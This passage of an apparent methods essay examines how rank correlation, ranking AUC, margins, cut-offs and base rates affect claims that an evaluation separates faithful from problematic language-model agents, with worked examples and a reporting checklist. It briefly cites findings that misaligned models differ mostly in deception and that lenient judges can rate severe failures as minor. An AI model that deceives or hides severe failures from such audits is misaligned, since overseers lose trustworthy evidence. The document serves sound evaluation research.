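With five tiers, rho is 0.96, even though the evaluation can't distinguish between models of the same size and separates faithful from problematic models no better than chance. Adding more tiers raises rho further without improving the evaluation.

Agreement between real benchmarks also depends on the range of models compared. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks with results from before 2024. They compared the LMSys Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with three other benchmarks, using the Arena's top 5, 10 and 15 models. Two benchmarks could agree well over a broad range of models but poorly over the few best ones, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

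A top-5 subset differs from a top-15 subset in size as well as range, and small subsets give erratic results. To isolate the effect of range, Perlitz and colleagues compared sets of models with adjacent ranks to random sets of the same size. Average tau was lower for the adjacent models, especially in small sets. Depending on which models were chosen, tau between the Arena and another chat benchmark, MT-Bench, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.

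Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and also reporting agreement within smaller groups of adjacent models. Sampling this way makes the correlation more stable but keeps the wide range that inflates it, so an evaluator interested in close comparisons also needs the results for the smaller groups. They also warn that a high correlation between two benchmarks may not mean they measure the same quality, because strong models may simply be strong at many things.

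Later studies have found the same contrast between broad and close comparisons. *RehearsalBench* found a rho of 0.92 between 12 models' rankings on the benchmark and on real company changes. The same five models led both rankings, and the same three came last. Sorting the models into these top, middle and bottom groups, then ordering them randomly within each group, would give an average rho of 0.88. Most models moved by at most one rank, so the order within the groups was better than random, but the middle of the ranking was fragile. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had scores between −1.18 and −0.98, and one model fell from second on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes.

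*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, compared models' accuracy on individual benchmarks with an overall estimate of their capability. On one benchmark, where the models were close in ability, the correlation was only 0.21. The same items might rank a more varied set of models well, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark is bad.

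*STRABLE* derives that, as two independent benchmarks grow, their rankings converge at a rate that eventually depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to distinguish. Two benchmarks will therefore reach a high tau with few items if the models are clearly different, but one close pair can keep the rankings from matching for much longer.

A ranking can also look stable when many of its gaps are too small to interpret. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew half of the items from its 899-item knowledge test and ranked the ten best models again. These rankings had an average tau of 0.89 with the ranking from the full test, and the leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. Yet score differences of less than about 2 percentage points were not statistically reliable. Every item in a half-sized test is also in the full test, which raises tau.

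One remedy is to ignore close pairs. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores, then checks whether the predictions rank pairs of models correctly, counting only pairs whose true scores differ by at least a chosen margin. Among pairs at least five points apart, the predictions ranked 92.1% correctly. This measure is easier to interpret than a single correlation over all the models, but it leaves out the pairs that matter most when a problematic model scores almost as well as a faithful one. For example, the standard faithful and low-effort peer reviewers score only 0.007 apart, so any larger margin would exclude them.

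### Severe failures that a correct order can hide

Gautam and colleagues rejected rank correlation for another reason when they chose judges for SimpleAudit. A judge can rank the models correctly while rating severe failures as minor. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model in a public service needs to know about those failures, not only which model has fewer of them.

In an invented example, a reliable judge and a lenient one each grade three models on 100 scenarios. SimpleAudit gives a severe failure 0 points, a minor problem 3 and a pass 4, then rescales the average to 0–100. The lenient judge marks 44% of the severe failures as minor problems and otherwise agrees with the reliable judge:

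| Model | Severe failures, reliable judge | Score, reliable judge | Severe failures, lenient judge | Score, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 75.0 | 14 | 83.3 |
| Y | 50 | 50.0 | 28 | 66.5 |
| Z | 75 | 25.0 | 42 | 49.8 |

The order is the same, so rho and tau are both 1. Ranking AUC would not reveal the problem either, because it is 1 with both judges if X is the safe model and Y and Z are the unsafe ones. This insensitivity is a serious weakness when choosing a judge, although Gautam and colleagues treat it as an advantage when testing separation because it lets them compare judges that differ only in strictness.

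They therefore had judges of different sizes grade the same transcripts and compared the grades with those of GPT-5, the strongest model in the study. Their main measure was the critical-miss rate, the share of the cases GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity that the other judge rated low or a pass. The weakest judge, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44% of these cases, while judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters each missed about 10%. When GPT-5 graded the transcripts again, it missed 4% of the cases it had flagged the first time, so even an identical judge would miss some.

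These rates measure agreement with GPT-5, not with human experts. A failure that GPT-5 overlooks doesn't count as a miss, however serious it is. But the rates detect the kind of leniency in the example, which no statistic based only on the order of the models could detect.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that when judges compared long responses, the settings that best preserved the responses' relative ranking differed from those that most often led to the right choice between two responses. Giving judges a reference answer produced the best accuracy but less consistent gains in rank correlation. The study recommends accuracy as the main measure, with rho and tau as supplements, partly because the two rank statistics don't suit every type of evaluation it covers.

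A single score can also hide which kind of failure occurred. Domingues and colleagues compared the separate scores for EMERGE's eight behaviours with the single misalignment rate from the eight older questions. Across 104 combinations of model and training data, the older rate correlated with the average of EMERGE's eight measures at a rho of 0.84. A 56-question version reached 0.90.

Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with the same misalignment rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median largest difference was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Most of the largest differences were in deception. If the problematic models in a pool are problematic because they deceive, an evaluator's scores could have a high rank correlation with overall misalignment and still fail to separate those models from the faithful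 ones.

### When rank correlation is the right test

Rank correlation is still a reasonable choice for Robertson's main question, whether a third of the scores would give the same ranking as the dense data. If a procedure that needs many scores has already been shown to separate faithful from problematic models, one that needs fewer scores and produces nearly the same ranking will usually separate them too.

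Suppose an expensive evaluation has an AUC of 0.95 on ten faithful and ten problematic models, and a cheaper version has a tau of 0.95 with it. The bound limits the fall in AUC to 0.0475, so the cheaper version's AUC must be at least 0.90. For PubMed, where the dense AUC is 0.983 and tau is 0.890, the bound guarantees a sparse AUC of only 0.58. Robertson's directly calculated AUC of 0.967 is therefore much better evidence than tau that the sparse scores still separate the agents.

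Rank correlation can still detect damage that ranking AUC misses. In a well-separated pool, noise will usually swap models with the same label long before it moves a problematic model above a faithful one. Such swaps lower rho and tau but leave the AUC unchanged. Singular value decomposition may be an example, since it had the same AUC on PubMed as the recommended method but a lower rho. In a pool with a smaller gap between the groups, the same amount of noise could lower the AUC too.

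However, a cheaper procedure can easily reach a high rank correlation. *Random Is Almost Enough?* shortened 70 benchmarks in four ways, including random selection, and the average rho was 0.930 with 20% of the items and 0.969 with half of them. Because shortening changes the ranks so little, the study uses the average error in the scores as its main measure instead.

An evaluator who relies on rank correlation also assumes that the expensive procedure will keep separating the groups when the models change. They might validate that procedure on models that give lazy answers, then use the cheaper version on models that subtly alter facts. The two procedures could agree perfectly on the new models and both rank them too high. To detect this, the evaluator would need labelled examples of the new kind of model, and could use those to compute the ranking AUC directly.

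## From a ranking to a decision about a model

A buyer or regulator often has to accept or reject a single new model. Ranking AUC describes pairs of models whose labels are already known, so even an AUC of 1 isn't enough to make that decision. The buyer or regulator also needs a cut-off score. How well the cut-off works depends on the gap between the scores of faithful and problematic models, the noise in the new model's average, how common problematic models are, and whether the new model resembles those in the pool. The best cut-off also depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

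### Two perfect AUCs with different margins

Suppose two scores each place four faithful models above four problematic ones. The margin is the lowest faithful average minus the highest problematic one. In this invented example, it is 0.30 for score A and 0.005 for score B:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful models | 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.75 | 0.620, 0.610, 0.605, 0.600 |
| Problematic models | 0.45, 0.42, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.595, 0.590, 0.580, 0.570 |
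| Ranking AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Margin | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Cut-off midway between the groups | 0.60 | 0.5975 |

Suppose an evaluator scores the same models on 100 new items, the averages in the table are the true ones, and each single score has noise of 0.12, roughly the level in Robertson's data. The difference between two models' averages then has a standard error of 0.12 × √(2/100) = 0.017. Score A's margin is nearly 18 times as large, so its groups will stay apart. With score B, the closest faithful and problematic models have a 38% chance of swapping places, and the expected AUC over all 16 pairs is about 0.88. Keeping the closest pair in the right order 95% of the time would take about 3,100 items with score B and one item with score A.

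The new items may also be slightly harder than the old ones. If every average falls by 0.02, the order stays the same and both AUCs are still 1. Score A's cut-off still works, but score B's now rejects three of the four faithful models. A shift of this size is ordinary. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difficulties of two random sets of 100 items typically differ by 0.028. Evaluators can guard against this by reusing the old items or by scoring a few known models alongside the new one.

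A margin is in the units of its score, so it is informative only when compared with the noise in that score. It also depends on just two models. Adding models can shrink the margin but never widen it, so a wide margin in a small pool is partly luck.

### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

A score can rank cases well while its default cut-off is useless. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B, a language model that reads medical scans, had an AUC of 0.921 for recognising normal scans. But at the default cut-off of 0.5 it recognised none of them, because it answered "no" every time. In another test, the default cut-off correctly classified 99.4% of the positive cases but only 10.8% of the negative ones. Moving the cut-off can fix such results without changing the AUC, but choosing a new one requires labelled cases.

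A cut-off based on an average score can also hide severe failures. Suppose one model passes 85 of 100 SimpleAudit scenarios and gets the lowest grade on the other 15, while a second passes 40 and has minor problems, worth 3 points out of 4, in the other 60. Both score 85 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues therefore separately report the critical rate, the share of scenarios with the lowest grade, which is 15% for the first model and zero for the second. They also compared Borealis and Gemma 3 as candidates for Norwegian public services and found that which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

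Repeated runs matter for this decision too. For the safe models, a single SimpleAudit run typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, so an evaluator who rejects a model for scoring 5 points below a cut-off on one run may be rejecting it because of chance variation.

### Error rates from four faithful models

A cut-off has two error rates: the share of faithful models it rejects and the share of problematic models it accepts. With four faithful models, the first can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even if the cut-off rejects none of them, the true rate could be high. A cut-off that wrongly rejects 53% of faithful models would still accept four out of four about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The same calculation for other pools gives:

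| Models in the group | Smallest step in the error rate | Upper 95% limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 53% |
| 10 | 10 points | 26% |
| 15 | 6.7 points | 18% |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 10% |
| 100 | 1 point | 3% |

These limits assume that the evaluator fixed the cut-off beforehand. Choosing it on the same models makes the observed error rates too low.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) illustrates the problem, although its agent classified texts rather than models. The agent had an AUC of 1.000 and correctly classified all 15 test texts, ten that broke the rules and five that followed them. The paper gives an interval of 0.80 to 1.00 for the overall accuracy. The separate error rates are even less certain. By the calculation above, the agent could miss up to 26% of texts that break the rules and wrongly flag up to 45% of those that don't.

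The PubMed results can also be converted into error rates. In the dense ranking, only one of the 60 pairs is in the wrong order, which leaves two sensible cut-offs. The lenient one accepts all four faithful agents and one of the 15 problematic ones. The strict one rejects all the problematic agents but also one of the four faithful ones, a 25% error rate on faithful agents.

### What each error costs

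Which of these two cut-offs is better depends on costs that the AUC leaves out. Let π be the share of problematic models among those an evaluator will see. Per model, the lenient cut-off costs π/15 times the cost of accepting a problematic model. The strict cut-off costs (1 − π)/4 times the cost of rejecting a faithful one. The strict cut-off is therefore cheaper if

cost of a wrong acceptance / cost of a wrong rejection > 3.75 × (1 − π)/π.

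If half of the new models are problematic, a wrong acceptance has to be more than 3.75 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The ratio rises to 34 if 10% are problematic and to 184 if 2% are. A developer screening hundreds of harmless fine-tuned models and a hospital buying one system could reasonably choose different cut-offs for the same score. The estimates of 1/15 and 1/4 are very rough, so these ratios only illustrate the method.

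Evaluators can't leave this choice to standard summary measures. In the constructed scenarios of *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), the cut-off with the best F1, a common measure of classifier performance, was not the one with the lowest cost. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly, treats the two kinds of error as equally important and hides how much their rates differ. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examined tools that check whether a source supports a text. On one data set, balanced accuracy was 77.7% for a tool called Bespoke-7B and 80% for GPT-4 Turbo. But Bespoke-7B's two shares were 26 points apart, at about 91% and 65%, while GPT-4 Turbo's were 11 points apart. The gap exceeded 20 points on 7 of the 14 data sets, and the paper recommends publishing both shares.

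### How common problematic models are

Suppose that a cut-off flags 90% of problematic models and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. These are assumed rates. Among 1,000 new models, the results depend heavily on how many are problematic:

| Problematic models | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged models that are problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
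| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

With 20 problematic models in 1,000, about five of every six flags are false alarms, even though the AUC is the same in every row. *Performance metrics in machine learning* makes the general point that precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, changes with the base rate even if both error rates stay fixed.

Validation pools can make a cut-off look much better than this because they contain so many problematic models. In the PubMed pool, 15 of the 19 labelled agents are problematic, so 97% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

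The small number of faithful models in the pool makes the problem worse, because most new models will be faithful. Suppose a cut-off makes no errors on the PubMed pool and 2% of new models are problematic. If the cut-off's true error rates are zero, every flag is correct. But with only four faithful models in the pool, we can't rule out that the cut-off wrongly flags 53% of faithful models. In that case, only about 4% of flags would be correct, even if it caught every problematic model.

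An evaluation can be useful even when a low share of its flags are correct. In the row with 20 problematic models, 884 models pass and only two of those are problematic. Flagging can work well as a first stage if a more careful and resource-intensive test follows, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a model.

### AUC and accuracy can disagree

Researchers have compared AUC with accuracy at a usable cut-off mainly for faithfulness metrics, which score single texts by how well they agree with a source. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested 11 such metrics on nine data sets. For each data set, Opitz set the cut-off using the other eight, then measured accuracy on the ninth, which is close to applying a metric to new material.

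The best metric depended on whether metrics were ranked by AUC or by accuracy. ANLI, a large language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, had the highest average AUC, at 81.5%. Q², which generates questions and compares the answers, came third with 80.7%. By accuracy, Q² came first with 75.0% and ANLI second with 74.0%. Opitz suggests this was partly because ANLI's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which may make it harder to find a cut-off that works elsewhere.

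The largest changes in rank are less informative. On one data set, BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, ranked last by AUC and second by accuracy. But BLEU and three other metrics had the same accuracy there, 89.8%, presumably because they gave every text the same label and about 90% of the texts had that label. When Opitz used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, Q² and ANLI tied at 40.7.

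Accuracy averaged 64.0% over all metrics and AUC averaged 73.9%, but the two aren't on a common scale, so the difference doesn't measure a loss in performance. Accuracy rose to 72.3% when Opitz set the cut-off using other texts from the same data set, which shows the effect of moving the cut-off more clearly.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that cut-offs for scoring single claims transferred well between two data sets, with a loss of at most 0.028. Cut-offs taken from a different scoring method did much worse because the two methods' scores are distributed differently.

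Some evaluators need the score to be a probability, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a problem. AUC doesn't test this either. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six methods for detecting false statements by language models. One method's probabilities matched the observed frequencies best after a correction to its scores, but its AUC was only 0.527. The method with the second-highest AUC, 0.638, gave probabilities that were off by 0.37 on average.

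### Matched pairs and overlapping scores

A metric can also order matched pairs well without allowing a good cut-off. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people insert a single error into summaries of news articles, which produced 889 pairs of an original reference summary and a slightly less faithful version. For each of 12 metrics, they computed consistency, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than its edited version, and AUC, which compares every original with every edited summary, including those of other articles.

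On the 693 pairs in which the researchers had asked for a particular type of error, three of the metrics scored as follows:

| Metric | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.2% |

BARTScore had the highest consistency of all 12 metrics but the fifth-highest AUC. Q² had the second-highest AUC but the second-lowest consistency.

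The cause is the same as when pooling models of different sizes lowers an AUC. A metric may detect the error, but its scores may differ more between articles than between the original and edited summaries of the same article. The edited summary of one article can then outscore the original summary of another, so no single cut-off separates faithful from unfaithful summaries.

Ma and colleagues suggest that such metrics need more calibration to widen the gap between the two groups. But applying one increasing function to all the scores can't change the AUC, because it preserves their order. To change the AUC, the correction would have to differ between articles, for example by subtracting each article's typical score.

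Evaluations of whole models have the same problem. SimpleAudit's AUC shows that the score can separate a safe model from its altered copy, but a new model from an unfamiliar family has no matching copy, so its score has to be compared with a cut-off. Differences between families may be larger than the effect of the alteration. Gautam and colleagues therefore limit their claims to differences between models tested with the same scenarios, auditor and judge, and don't treat a score as certification that a model is safe.

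### When the new model differs from the pool

An AUC does not show how a score will behave on a new kind of model. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four ways of detecting wrong answers on two small language models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, came last on Llama-3.2-3B with an AUC of 0.691 and first on Qwen2.5-3B with 0.892. But the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, so the uncertainty intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. The reversal could be due to chance.

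Changing the format of responses can also move scores past a fixed cut-off. Robertson and Koyejo altered summaries of Reddit stories in four ways that kept their content, such as changing the case of every fifth character or adding a row of X's. All four raised the average TVD-MI score, by 0.029 to 0.113. The item-level AUC fell from 0.772 to between 0.707 and 0.759. Faithful agents still tended to score higher, but a cut-off set on the unaltered summaries would have become more lenient. A cut-off for TVD-MI scores would also need a fixed panel of comparison agents.

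### Measures that keep magnitude

Several recent measures account for how much models' scores differ, which AUC and rank correlation ignore. The discriminability score in *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the standard deviation of the models' scores, divided by their mean, with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02. Qian and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.4 means the benchmark differentiates models well and a value below 0.2 means it differentiates them very little.

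Discriminability adds information that rank agreement does not capture. In a comparison of 15 benchmarks across 11 models, the science test ARC had an average tau with related benchmarks of 0.79, tied for the highest, but the lowest discriminability score, 0.11. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had the lowest average tau, 0.52, but one of the highest discriminability scores, 0.74.

However, dividing by the mean gives benchmarks with low scores an advantage. Scores spanned 39 points on ARC (56 to 95%) and only 21 on IFBench (11 to 32%), but IFBench had the higher discriminability score, 0.31, because its mean was much lower. The result also depends on whether successes or failures are reported. Subtracting every average from 1 raises the discriminability score of Score A in the first example from 0.33 to 0.49. The measure is especially unsuitable for TVD-MI, whose scores can be negative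 and could have a mean near zero.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to find benchmarks that give all models nearly the same score and therefore rank them by noise. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines the score differences between pairs of models with the overall spread of scores, and separately considers how much room for improvement a benchmark has left.

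These three measures of spread don't account for noise in the scores, as the signal-to-noise ratio of Heineman and colleagues does. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, counts the pairs of models it can reliably tell apart. It resamples the items 2,000 times and counts a pair as separated if the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero. It separated 97.0% of the 861 pairs, compared with 44 to 80% for each of 15 earlier benchmarks. With 6,238 items, even a very small difference can count as reliable, so the paper also compares the benchmarks using equal numbers of items.

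The following values for scores A and B are calculated from the invented averages. With 100 items, two models are reliably different if their averages differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.033:

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability score | 0.33 | 0.015 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.18 | 0.014 |
| Reliably different pairs, all models | 22 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Reliably different pairs, faithful against problematic | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

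All four measures show that score B is much weaker, but only the last uses the labels. Randomly shuffling score A's eight averages among the models would not change the first three measures. An evaluator could therefore publish the last measure next to the AUC, counting only pairs in which the faithful model scores reliably higher.

Cohen's *d* is less helpful here, even when computed from the spread among models instead of items. It is about 10 for score A and 2.5 for score B, and both would normally count as very large effects. Score B's *d* is large because its groups are far apart relative to the small spread within them.

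### A reporting checklist

Seven entries give readers most of what they need to judge a claim of separation. The table lists them for Robertson's PubMed and ICLR results. Entries marked "calculated" are derived from published figures.

| What to report | PubMed (medical summaries) | ICLR (peer reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes and source of the labels | 4 faithful, 15 problematic, 11 left out; labels from an earlier study's prompts, but the appendix describes different agents | 29 agents; group sizes not reported |
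| Plot of every model's average | Not reported | Not reported; the earlier study gives averages for five agents |
| Ranking AUC and number of pairs | 0.983 dense, 0.967 sparse; 59 and 58 of 60 pairs (calculated) | 0.646 sparse, dense not reported; number of pairs not reported, 31 of 48 would fit (calculated) |
| Interval over models | Not reported; the published 0.942–0.983 keeps the agents fixed; 0.87–1.00 for the sparse AUC (calculated) | Not reported; about 0.31–0.98 if there are 48 pairs (calculated) |
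| Reference ranking for rho and tau | Dense scores, which include the sparse ones; rho 0.972, tau 0.890 | Dense scores, which include the sparse ones; rho 0.950, tau not reported |
| AUC for each problematic type | Not reported | Not reported |
| Margin, with the noise in an average | Not reported; zero or negative, because the AUC is below 1 (calculated) | Not reported; −0.076 among the five agents in the earlier study (calculated) |

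The plot is the most useful of the missing entries. If the labels were marked on it, readers could calculate the AUC, the number of pairs, the margin and the AUC for each problematic type, and see whether one unusual agent produces the result. Most of the gaps could be filled without new scoring, because Robertson has released the code and the sampling masks, and the responses and critic judgements already exist. An interval that covers other underlying language models would require new scoring, because the agents appear to share a single model.
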